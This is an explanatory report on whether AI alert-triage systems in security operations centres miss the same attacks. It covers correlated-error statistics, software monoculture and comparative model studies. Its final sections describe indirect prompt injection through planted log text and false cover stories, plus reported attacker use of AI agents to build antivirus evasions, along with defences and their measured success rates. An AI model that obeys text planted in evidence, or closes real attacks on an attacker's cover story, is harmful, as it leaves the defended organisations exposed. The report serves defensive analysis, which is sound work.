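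No published study appears to have measured how much this feedback raises the miss rate in a working SOC. Testing a new model against the SOC's own closure records would not reveal the extra misses, because a model that repeats the old one's mistakes would appear accurate. The SOC can avoid some of this feedback by recording which closures a person investigated independently and using only those to train and test the next model.

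## Why do shared misses matter more than separate ones?

A second check helps a SOC only when it catches attacks that the first check misses. If both checks miss the same attacks, the SOC gains almost nothing from having both, however low their separate miss rates are. When many organisations share the same misses, a single attack can get past all of them at once, even though the average number of misses is no higher.

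### Two checks on one attack

Suppose a triage agent misses 10% of attacks, and a second model that reviews the alerts it closes would also miss 10% if it worked alone. Together they would miss just 1% of attacks (10% of 10%) only if the reviewer did as well on the attacks the agent missed as on the others, which is unlikely when some attacks are harder to recognise than others.

Let *b*(*x*) be the chance that the agent misses attack *x*, and *t*(*x*) the chance that the reviewer misses it. If the two judge each attack separately, the chance that both miss it is *b*(*x*)*t*(*x*). With E standing for the average over all attacks, the definition of covariance gives:

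E[*bt*] = E[*b*]E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

Here E[*b*]E[*t*] is the 1% that comes from multiplying the miss rates. The covariance is positive when attacks that are hard for one check tend to be hard for the other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) uses this formula to analyse what happens when related AI models write, defend and test the same software.

Suppose 8% of attacks are of a hard kind that the agent and the reviewer each miss 90% of the time. If each misses 10% of attacks overall, each misses about 3% of the rest. Hard attacks that both miss make up 0.08 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 6.5%, of all attacks, and the rest add about 0.1%, for a total of 6.6%. The reviewer therefore catches only about a third of what the agent misses, instead of the nine tenths it would catch if their misses were independent.

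If a different 8% of attacks is hard for each check instead, only 0.5% of attacks get past both, compared with 1% for independent checks. Ghanem credits Littlewood and Miller with showing in theory that deliberately different methods can achieve this.

Checks that influence each other can also miss the same attacks, even if no attack is unusually hard to detect. At the error rates in the trial of Microsoft's phishing agent, about 9% of malicious emails would get past both the agent and the analysts, compared with 3.8% if their misses were independent. The difference is probably mostly because the analysts saw the agent's verdict.

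### How much are ten checks worth?

Statisticians often express shared error as an effective number of independent checks. If the errors of *N* checks have an average correlation of *r*, the effective number is *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which applies the formula to AI models that judge text, traces it to Kish's work from 1965.

The formula comes from averaging. If one check's error has variance *v*, the average error of *N* independent checks has variance *v*/*N*. A correlation of *r* between the errors raises this to *v*(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)/*N*. The effective number is the number of independent checks that would give the same variance. Ten checks with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and twenty are equivalent to about 1.9. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*,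 which is 2 here, however many checks one adds.

A SOC should not use the effective number to calculate how many attacks get past every check. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula describes the averaging of errors, and the chance that all the checks miss can vary enormously for the same correlation. Take ten checks that each miss 10% of attacks:

- In one SOC, all ten always miss the same 5.3% of attacks, and each misses 5% of the rest.
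- In another, each check misses 55% of the attacks in a group that makes up 18% of the total, and catches everything else.

The correlation is 0.5 in both SOCs, so the effective number of independent checks is 1.8 in both. But 5.3% of attacks get past all ten checks in the first SOC, compared with only about 0.05% in the second, where at least one check usually catches even a hard attack. A SOC therefore needs to know whether its checks always miss a kind of attack or only sometimes miss it.

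### From flight software to monoculture

Engineers faced this problem long before AI triage. To make critical software safer, some proposed having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and taking the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that separately written programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard. They compared the programs to two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected if they were independent.

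Even modest differences in difficulty between inputs can increase the number of programs needed to reach a given failure rate. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single program failed about once in 5,000 runs, and no input caused more than 10% of the programs to fail. If failures were independent, combining five programs would reduce the failure rate below one in a billion, but in the example it took seventeen. These figures come from a distribution that Eckhardt and Lee assumed because they had little data on real programs.

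In their model, voting can also make matters worse. If most programs get an input wrong, adding more programs makes a wrong majority more likely. Similarly, if a SOC let three models vote on whether to close an alert, the majority would miss 97% of the attacks that each model misses 90% of the time.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, and the researchers ran each version on one million random test cases. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, roughly ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight versions failed together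 on two of those cases.

The students had not copied from each other, but several had made similar mistakes in geometry, such as overlooking one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both universities, so recruiting from two places had not prevented the overlap. Knight and Leveson warn that their result concerns one small program and may not extend to others.

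*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. A majority vote of three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Redundancy therefore helps even when errors are correlated, but less than it would if they were independent.

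Security researchers extended the idea from programs that vote together to computers that face the same attacker. They borrowed the term "monoculture" from farming, where a single disease can destroy a field planted with one crop. Geer says in *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope* that Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to use the word this way, in 1997.

The best-known version of the argument is about Microsoft Windows, which dominated personal computing. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) distinguished redundancy from diversity. A spare computer protects an organisation against a random fault, but not against an attack that works equally well on the spare. Worms such as Slammer spread quickly because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers". The industry association that published the report had long campaigned against Microsoft's dominance,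 which is a reason for caution about the report's policy proposals, but the point about spare computers doesn't depend on those proposals.

A shared system can also do harm without an attack. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm either ranks the candidates itself or uses a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second must take the next name on the same list. If it used its own ranking instead, it would judge the remaining candidates independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions, each firm does better by choosing the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither used it.

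This result doesn't transfer directly to SOCs, because one SOC can catch an attack without leaving fewer for others to catch. The harm may be limited even in hiring, since *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. But the general lesson still applies: the best tool for each organisation separately may not be the best for all of them together.

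### What two checks can share

Ghanem lists six things that AI systems can have in common. In alert triage, they might look like this:

| What the checks share | Example in a SOC |
|---|---|
| Data | Both models learned from the same threat reports or past closures |
| Base model | Two suppliers built their agents on the same LLM |
| Training and supplier | One company trained both models and tested them on the same cases |
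| Tools and prompts | Both agents search the same logs and reputation database |
| Method of checking | Both are trained models, and neither is a fixed rule |
| Standard for judging | Both ask whether activity looks normal, not whether anyone authorised it |

Buying from two suppliers deals with only part of this list. The suppliers may use the same base model, and even different base models learn from much of the same public text. Different models can also miss the same attack because of the SOC itself. If the SOC never kept the log that would reveal the attack, no agent will find it.

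Gaps in shared training data are particularly hard to correct because training more models on the same data does not fill them. Suppose one attack in 1,000 is of a certain kind. A training set of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it, in which case no model trained only on that set would see one. Increasing the set to 5,000 attacks would reduce the chance of having no examples to 0.7%. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study the chance that several models all get the same case wrong. They show that retraining on the same data helps only when the error comes from randomness in the training process, so that some of the models get the case right.

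Ghanem therefore recommends measuring shared failures instead of inferring them from suppliers' names. One measure is the share of cases that both checks miss, divided by the share expected if they failed independently. In the example with the shared hard attacks, that ratio is 6.6. It can differ between kinds of attack and change whenever a supplier updates a model. Ghanem reports no original experiment and presents it as an untested hypothesis that related models will fail together when they write, defend and test software.

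### One hundred organisations

Sharing a triage system has a different effect when we look across many organisations. Suppose the same attack reaches 100 of them, and each one's triage misses 5% of attacks. Their errors might be independent, or all 100 might use one system that gives the same verdict everywhere.

| | Independent triage | One shared system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average number that miss | 5 | 5 |
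| Chance that at least one misses | 99.4% | 5% |
| Chance that more than ten miss | About 1% | 5% |
| Chance that all 100 miss | Practically zero | 5% |

An attacker who needs only one victim, and doesn't care which, does far better when organisations triage independently, while one who wants to disrupt a whole industry does better when they share a system. Whether diversity is safer therefore depends on how much worse it is for many organisations to fail together than one at a time.

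Failing together is probably worse. Organisations that catch an attack can warn the others, and with independent triage about 95 of the 100 could do so. With the shared system, one attack in twenty would leave nobody able to warn the others from triage. In the 3CX compromise, SentinelOne's alerts came a week before the attack became public. Simultaneous failures would also leave many victims competing for the same outside experts to investigate and repair the damage.

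But an organisation that considers only its own losses has little reason to pay for diversity, since its own chance of a miss is 5% with or without it. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve researchers, reach a similar conclusion about financial institutions in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. In their models, a shared AI model creates a risk that adding more institutions can't dilute, and each institution spends too little on prevention because others receive part of the benefit. Their numbers are illustrative, so the paper explains how the risk could arise but not how large it is.

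Real organisations fall between the two extremes. If 40 of the 100 use the same system and the rest are independent, the average is still five misses, but there is a 5% chance that at least 40 miss together.

### When the attacker chooses the attack

A miss rate is an average over the attacks in a test or in a SOC's history, so common attacks count for more than rare ones. Attackers do not have to keep to those proportions. If they find a kind of attack that triage usually misses, they can use it every time.

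Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive at random from a distribution that doesn't change. That may be reasonable for many accidental failures, but an attacker breaks the assumption. The two checks that each miss 10% of attacks show how much this matters:

| Where the checks are weak | Both miss, average attack | Both miss, attacker's best choice |
|---|---:|---:|
| All attacks equally hard | 1% | 1% |
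| Each finds a different 8% hard | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| Both find the same 8% hard | 6.6% | 81% |

Each check has the same miss rate in all three rows. With the shared blind spot, an attacker who knows about it gets past both checks 81% of the time. If the blind spots differ, the attacker's best choice succeeds only 2.7% of the time, because each check usually catches the attacks that the other usually misses.

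An average miss rate can hide an even larger gap when a type of attack is rare. A type that makes up one in 1,000 attacks in a test can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate, even if every check always misses it. That increase is easy to overlook, but the average would understate the SOC's risk if attackers switched to that type.

A shared blind spot is also more valuable to an attacker, who can find it once and use it against every organisation with the same system. The attacker still has to find it, though, and be able to do harm using only activity that the system misses.

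### The case for shared tools

A good shared tool can still be better than several worse ones. In the two-check example, a single tool that missed 5% of attacks would beat two tools that each missed 10% and together missed 6.6%. Similarly, if the 100 organisations each built their own triage and it missed 20% of attacks, an attack would get past 20 of them on average, compared with five if they all used the shared system that misses 5%.

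If harm is proportional to the number of victims, the shared system is the better choice. Separate systems would lead to less expected harm only if a failure at all 100 organisations caused more than 20 times as much harm as failures at 20 of them. Since there would be five times as many victims, the harm to each would have to be more than four times as great. This assumes that the mix of attacks stays the same. The case for sharing is weaker if attackers can find and repeatedly use whatever the shared system misses.

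Another advantage of a shared product is that when the supplier learns of a missed attack, one fix can protect every customer, whereas 100 separate tools might need 100 fixes. But someone has to discover the miss first. If every customer's triage closed the alert, the discovery must come from another source, such as a threat hunter or an account holder.

Corrections can also make the remaining errors more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off in programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. The lower miss rate is usually worth the lost diversity, but a SOC can't assume that two products will stay as different as they were when it bought them.

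Security was already concentrated before AI triage arrived. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that organisations already rely on the same code, a few cloud services and a small group of antivirus companies that work closely together. Human analysts also share training and sources, as the 3CX case showed. AI triage should therefore be compared with today's partly shared defences, not with 100 organisations that make independent errors. AI could increase shared misses if a few models replaced many different analysts and products, but it might reduce them if a SOC added an AI unlike its existing tools.

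Lohn suggests people could also instruct an AI defender to vary its approach. According to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Microsoft planned to build variety into Windows Vista by scrambling code to make it more resistant to worms, although Geer still thought the risks of monoculture remained. In triage, variation could help when a model recognises an attack on some attempts but not others. It would do little if the model had never learned the relevant signs, or if every attempt relied on the same incomplete logs.

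## Do different AI systems miss the same attacks?

Different AI systems miss the same attacks more often than chance would predict, but they also catch many of each other's misses. Only a few small tests have compared systems alert by alert. Their results suggest that an agent's design affects which attacks it misses at least as much as the model inside it does. Two models shared most of their misses when they ran in the same agent, and one model missed quite different alerts when it ran in different agents.

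### Five approaches on one model

Tsegai and colleagues ran all five of their approaches on the same 225 attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH. All five missed 26 of the alerts (12%), and all five caught 32 (14%). They don't report how much overlap to expect by chance, but it can be estimated from their miss rates. If the approaches missed alerts independently, all five would miss about 4% of the alerts (0.404 × 0.511 × 0.516 × 0.542 × 0.702) and, multiplying the catch rates in the same way, all five would catch about 2%.

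| Attack alerts | Observed | Expected if misses were independent |
|---|---:|---:|
| All five approaches missed | 26 | 9 |
| Some missed and some caught | 167 | 212 |
| All five approaches caught | 32 | 4 |

Of the 26 attack alerts that all five approaches missed, 20 came from an intruder's scan for weaknesses in WordPress, software that runs many websites. Four came from directory enumeration, in which an intruder guesses the names of files and folders on a server. The scan set off 94 alerts in total and the enumeration 126, so all five approaches missed the same 21% of the WordPress alerts and the same 3% of the directory alerts. Ambiguous records explain few of the shared misses, because only two of the 26 alerts had a log line that, ignoring its time and process number, also appeared in harmless activity.

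The 225 alerts came from one simulated attack, and many came from the same scan, so they carry much less information than 225 separate attacks would. Another intruder's scan might produce more overlap or less.

All five approaches used GPT-4.1, but they didn't all miss the same attacks. Direct-Prompt missed 91 attack alerts, and at least one other approach caught 65 of them. Two suppliers that build on the same model could therefore have quite different blind spots if their agents search for evidence differently. Because the comparison used only one model, it can't show whether different models share misses.

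The researchers are more hopeful and conclude that many of the misses depend on how an agent investigates. Between them, the five approaches escalated 199 of the 225 attack alerts (88.4%), while the best single approach escalated 59.6%. AIDA, the researchers' redesigned agent, also supports this conclusion. It used the same model and caught 23 of the 26 alerts that the other five had all missed.

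But the 88.4% is lower than the 96% the five approaches would reach if they missed attacks independently. A SOC could reach 88.4% only by escalating every alert that any of the approaches flagged, including 143 of the 1,022 harmless ones. A majority vote can lose most of this benefit. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of legal questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

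### Two models in one agent

In the same paper, Tsegai and colleagues compared models more directly by running AIDA on 300 alerts, 54 of them from the attack, first with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and then with several models that anyone can download. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5 9B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, each missed four attack alerts and raised one false alarm. Their verdicts differed on only two of the 300 alerts.

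The two models must therefore have shared at least three of their four misses each. If they had shared only two, they would have disagreed on four attack alerts. If their misses were independent, they would have shared about 0.3 on average. The correlation between their misses is at least 0.73, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical.

Four misses is a small sample, and some of them may have been alerts that nobody could tell from harmless activity. Because the models had the same instructions, search tools and rules for closing an alert, the overlap is better evidence about two models inside one product than about two competing products.

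Gemma 4 31B, from Google, caught all 54 attack alerts in the same test, including every one that GPT-4.1 and Qwen missed. It also escalated about 31 of the 246 harmless alerts, so it may have been more likely to flag any alert as an attack, rather than better at recognising the attacks the other two missed.

A miss in another scenario shows how checks inside an agent can fail together. AIDA has separate investigator, critic and judge roles. On one alert from a directory scan, the investigator searched for a web address that occurred only once in the scan, so it found only the original alert. The critic and the judge received the same incomplete evidence, and all three roles agreed to close the alert. Using a different model for each role might have led to the same mistake, because none of the models would have had the rest of the scan.

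In SIABench, GPT-5 and three other models each missed one of the five attack alerts in the smaller set. If each had missed one at random, the chance that all four missed the same one would be less than 1%. We can't tell from the totals Jajodia and colleagues report whether they did. To show whether models miss the same attacks, a benchmark has to report which alerts each model missed as well as how many.

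### When two classifiers agree

Some triage systems run two models on each alert and ask a person to review it only when the models disagree. If both models make the same mistake, they agree, and nobody reviews the alert. *Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies this weakness and calls it "correlated agreement blindness".

The researchers used UNSW-NB15, a public collection of network traffic that mixes normal activity with synthetic attacks. They sorted its records into four levels of severity: normal, low, medium and high. They trained two older kinds of classifier, neither of them a language model, on 175,341 records and tested them on another 82,332. One was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The other, k-nearest neighbours, gives a record the label most common among the five most similar training records.

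The forest was wrong on 19.3% of the test records and the neighbour method on 19.7%. Both were wrong on 13.4% of the records, whereas independent errors would have overlapped on 3.8%. The correlation between their errors was 0.61. The two methods work very differently, but they used the same 30 features of each record and learned from the same training data. A record whose features resembled those of the wrong class could mislead both.

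These errors include false alarms as well as missed attacks, so the 13.4% isn't a miss rate. For instance, after combining the two classifiers' verdicts, the system rated 28% of normal traffic as low severity. McDonnell and colleagues treat severity ratings that are too low as the dangerous kind of error, and report that 90.6% of them occurred when the classifiers agreed.

That figure overstates how much of the problem comes from agreement. It covers only the dangerous errors left after applying a rule that takes the more severe rating whenever the classifiers disagree. The rule removed 92.8% of the dangerous errors that involved disagreement, so most of the remaining ones involved agreement. Working backwards, there were about 3,960 dangerous errors before the rule, and the classifiers agreed on 1,625 of them, or 41%. A system that asked for human review only when the classifiers disagreed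 would not have sent any of those 1,625 records for review.

The paper also argues that the blindness gets worse as models improve. When the researchers made the forest larger, its accuracy rose by half a percentage point, the error correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.61, and disagreements fell from 15.3% to 13.8% of records. This is weak evidence for a general trend because the changes are small, the researchers changed the feature set at the same time, and the share of dangerous errors that involved agreement barely changed.

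In a more informative test, they replaced the neighbour method with a third method, a support vector machine, which separates classes by drawing a boundary between them. On the network data, the error correlation with the forest fell from 0.61 to 0.52, and fewer severity ratings were too low. On a second dataset, about hospital readmissions, the same change raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.70, and more ratings were too low. A SOC therefore can't tell from the names of two methods whether they will make different mistakes on its own alerts.

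### Do false alarms overlap less?

A benchmark of attack investigations seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick on 51 scenarios, each containing logs of activity on Linux or Windows computers. One task was to decide whether a section of log showed an attack. The other three were to find specific activity, such as data theft.

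Across the four tasks, 350 distinct false positives each came from only one or two of the five models, and 19 came from four or more. The researchers suggest that a SOC could reduce false positives by combining models.

False positives shared by four or more models were rare, but more common than chance would predict. On the larger set of logs in the triage task, the five models flagged 12, 12, 24, 115 and 116 of 145 harmless sections. If the models had erred independently at those rates, four or more of them would have flagged the same section in about three cases, but this happened in 14. Grouping false positives from "one or two" models also hides overlap within pairs. The two Gemini models each flagged about 80% of the sections, so they must have had at least 86 in common.

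In 18 of the 19 common false positives, the models relied heavily on the names of files, programs or tasks. For example, several models treated a harmless scheduled task as an attack because it was named "clear_logs". Relying on names might also lead models to miss attacks that use ordinary names, but the benchmark included no attacks designed to deceive a model.

None of this settles whether the models miss the same attacks. A false positive requires activity that looks suspicious, while a miss can come from a missing log or an empty search, which would affect every model. Models that flag most harmless activity will also miss very few attacks. When the logs were condensed into a simpler format, four of the five models caught all ten attacks in the triage task, so no two models missed the same attack.

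The models missed far more in the harder task of finding an intruder's movements from one computer to another. On the larger set of logs, they found between one and seven of the 19 movements. Anand and colleagues didn't compare which ones each model missed. They explain that false positives were more numerous and gave them a specific item and a written reason for flagging it to study, whereas a miss often leaves nothing. But they published the correct answers and the models' outputs, so others could make the comparison.

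### Shared mistakes on other tasks

Much larger studies have measured shared errors on tasks outside security. Their figures can't all be applied to triage, because they measure different things.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On the other leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

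The 60% figure measures how often two models gave the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. It has no equivalent in triage, because closing the alert is the only wrong answer when an attack is real, so two models that both miss the attack always give the same answer. A SOC needs to know how often both models are wrong, which the figure does not measure.

A second and possibly more relevant finding is that more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. On the first leaderboard, when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement on wrong answers was about 13 percentage points higher. Having the same developer added 2 points. On the second leaderboard, the effects were about 5 points for accuracy and 7 for having the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*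 (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure based on the probability each model assigned to each answer.

Better triage models might therefore miss fewer attacks but share more of their remaining misses. This trend could partly reflect errors in the tests, though. If the answer key is wrong on a question, good models will agree with each other and be marked wrong, and such questions make up a larger share of a good model's recorded mistakes. Tests that use analysts' verdicts as the answer key could have the same problem.

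The study closest to triage is *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), which asked 15 models to accept or reject simple claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". Accepting a false claim resembles dismissing an alert about a real attack as harmless. On average, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.25, and both models accepted 13.3% of the false claims.

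The researchers also tested whether models from different families (series of related models) fail together less often. They used probes, simple classifiers that judge a claim from the model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one kind of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted was similar, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another kind, that share was slightly higher across families. Differences in accuracy mattered more than family, and the share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs. A second model from another family may therefore be a poor choice if it makes many more errors than the first.

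*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors of four small models on questions with two possible answers, many of them about common misconceptions. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models.

These correlations are easier to interpret as a share of missed attacks. Suppose two triage models each miss 10% of attacks:

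| Error correlation | Where it comes from | Both models miss | Share of one model's misses that the other catches |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | Independent errors | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.25 | Gorbett and colleagues, pairs of models | 3.3% | 68% |
| 0.40 | Begin and colleagues, different models | 4.6% | 54% |
| 0.68 | Begin and colleagues, same model | 7.1% | 29% |

If triage resembled these tasks, a different model would catch between half and two thirds of the first model's misses, and a second run of the same model would catch less than a third. The overlap between GPT-4.1 and Qwen in AIDA was greater than expected from any of these rows, possibly because a quiz question contains everything a model needs to read, whereas triage models can also lack the same evidence.

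Begin and colleagues also found that the correlation between runs of one model depends on how developers train and configure it. Training a model to favour the answers that people prefer raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Making the answers more random lowered the correlation, but the most random setting also reduced accuracy.

Two other studies report higher correlations. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough estimates of quantities. With the effect of extreme answers limited, the correlation between different models' errors was about 0.64–0.67, and models from the same family were not clearly more alike. Repeated runs of one model varied independently around that model's usual answer, so averaging many runs would remove the random variation but leave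 the error that the models share.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and Spiro concludes that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise". These correlations make the models look more alike than they are, because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so all three models' errors on a question include the same outcome.

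This effect can be large. Suppose half of the events happen, and two forecasters independently choose random probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86. The models in the study did much better than random guessing and may well share mistakes, but a correlation of 0.74–0.82 doesn't show that they do. So the study isn't evidence that using three different triage models is little better than using one.

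### Can a SOC predict which models will fail together?

Comparing how two models write would be a convenient way for a SOC to predict whether they will miss the same attacks, if it worked. Tieman and Markou (2026) tested a version of this idea on 38 models in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They collected each model's responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well pairs of responses compressed together, since texts that share patterns compress better together. They removed the effects of response length and character mix from this measure.

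They then found that pairs of models with less similar responses tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks, after allowing for accuracy and for similarity in what the responses meant. But the average correlation was only −0.22, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in how pairs ranked on shared wrong answers. Similarity in meaning predicted shared wrong answers no better.

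Even a weak signal had some practical value. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of similar accuracy. Tieman and Markou didn't test agents that use tools, where shared searches and logs could matter more than shared writing habits. For now, a SOC would have to run two triage systems on alerts with known answers to find out whether they miss the same attacks.

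### Across products and organisations

None of these studies compared commercial triage products on the same attacks, or checked whether separate organisations closed alerts from the same attack. The evidence about shared misses across an industry is therefore indirect.

Two organisations that run the same model on identical evidence will probably make many of the same mistakes, especially if the supplier limits the randomness of the model's answers. In tests by Begin and colleagues, one small model's errors had a correlation of 0.85 between runs at the least random setting. Real organisations differ in their logs, detection rules and instructions to the AI, and ALERT-BENCH shows that one model's verdicts can change a great deal depending on how it investigates. Investigation methods would vary less among customers of a single product than among the five approaches in that test, because the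 supplier designs the investigation for all its customers.

Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job, each of which interviewed the quarter of applicants that its AI model ranked highest. If the firms had chosen independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. If every firm had used the same model, the figure would have been 75%. When the firms used different models, it was about 20%. Using different models therefore prevented most of the shared rejections, but far more remained than chance would produce.

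Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so rejecting them may have been correct. But if 20 SOCs close alerts from the same attack as harmless, all 20 are wrong. To measure how often that happens, researchers would have to send the same attacks through many organisations' triage systems and count, for each attack, how many systems closed every resulting alert.

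## Can attackers exploit a shared blind spot?

Attackers could probably exploit a shared blind spot, but no published report appears to show that anyone has done so against AI triage. In tests, planted text has changed AI models' verdicts, and defences have reduced that effect without removing it. Attackers have put text aimed at AI tools into real malware, though the researchers who found it did not show that it had deceived any victim's tool.

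### What an attacker would need

An attacker can exploit a blind spot at many organisations only if the AI triage repeatedly misses the same kind of attack, the attacker can discover this, and enough targets share the blind spot.

An attacker can exploit a blind spot even if triage misses the attack only some of the time. Suppose a method gets past triage one time in three. Against one target it will probably fail, but against 20 targets with independent results, it would get past triage at about seven. Attacks that set off several alerts are harder to hide. If an attack set off three alerts and triage judged each one independently, triage would close all three only about 4% of the time.

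Learning of a miss is harder, because a SOC doesn't show outsiders its verdicts. An attacker who sees no reaction can't tell whether the SOC closed the alert, left it in a queue or began investigating. A widely sold product makes this easier, because someone who obtains a copy can test attacks against it first. Criminals already test against conventional security software this way. *Hackers Used Claude To Engineer 70 Antivirus Evasion Tactics, Sophos Finds* reports that one group used AI agents to build and test more than 70 ways of evading leading products. The group claimed rising success, but investigators found no evidence for it. Testing can also give an attacker away. The security company Sophos noticed this group after a machine on a client's network set off alerts.

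Shared base models could make attacks even easier, because an attacker could look for a weakness in the model without having the product. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people planted instructions in material that AI agents were reading. All 13 models were vulnerable, with attacks succeeding on 0.5% of attempts against the most robust model and 8.5% against the least robust. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that models from the same provider tended to have similar weaknesses in another public competition.

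Attackers had an easier job in the competition than they would against a SOC. Participants saw the agent's earlier conversation, got immediate feedback, and could try a strategy that had worked on one model against the others. Weaknesses also don't always carry over from one model to another. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that worked on the Chinese model Qwen but on none of the closed models.

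Differences between organisations make a shared blind spot harder to exploit. The ALERT-BENCH results suggest that a weakness in a base model may not appear in every product built on it, and local logs and detection rules vary too. But most SOCs in the SOC-CMM survey used AI products without customising them, which leaves fewer differences for an attacker to account for. Frequent updates also help defenders, because a supplier may fix a weakness before anyone exploits it, and an attacker who wants to be sure an attack still works has to test it again after each update.

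### Imitating normal work and planting instructions

An attacker can try to get an alert closed by making the activity look like normal work, which can deceive people as well as AI. The intruders who logged in to the supercomputing centre with stolen accounts did this. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* describes recent malware set up to make some of its traffic resemble ordinary use of an AI service. Screening for suspicious text is little help here because the activity may contain none. Triage requires finding out whether anyone authorised the activity, which often takes local knowledge.

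The other risk, indirect prompt injection, is specific to language models. Logs and emails contain text that outsiders wrote, and an LLM receives it in the same input as the SOC's instructions. The LLM may therefore follow an instruction that an attacker planted in the evidence. A classifier that uses a fixed set of numerical features doesn't take instructions, so this attack doesn't work on it.

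Some planted text falls between the two. The cover stories in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* gave the Gemini models a false reason to think the activity was harmless, which led them to close more real attacks. A filter that looks only for instructions could let such a story through. A SOC would do better to check the story against a record that the attacker can't edit.

### Separating evidence from instructions

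*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) lists several defences that existing systems use. Some process untrusted content in isolation, for example by giving it to a separate model. Others train the model to distinguish instructions from data, or limit the tools an agent may use.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested simpler measures that a SOC could add without retraining a model. They planted text in synthetic logs of attacks and asked GPT-4o-mini to classify the activity, summarise it or recommend a response. The table gives the average share of planted texts that succeeded.

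| Defence | All three tasks | Classification only |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 26.6% | 21% |
| Mark log text as untrusted data | 17.3% | 8% |
| Mark it and remove suspicious phrases | 13.2% | 11% |
| Mark it and restrict answers to fixed options | 11.8% | 12% |

In classification, the task closest to triage, marking log text as untrusted reduced successful attacks from 21% to 8%. Neither extra measure improved on that, and the strongest defence overall was not the best for this task. Restricting the model to a set of permitted answers can't prevent a false closure when "benign" is one of them. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, so these percentages are weak evidence about current products.

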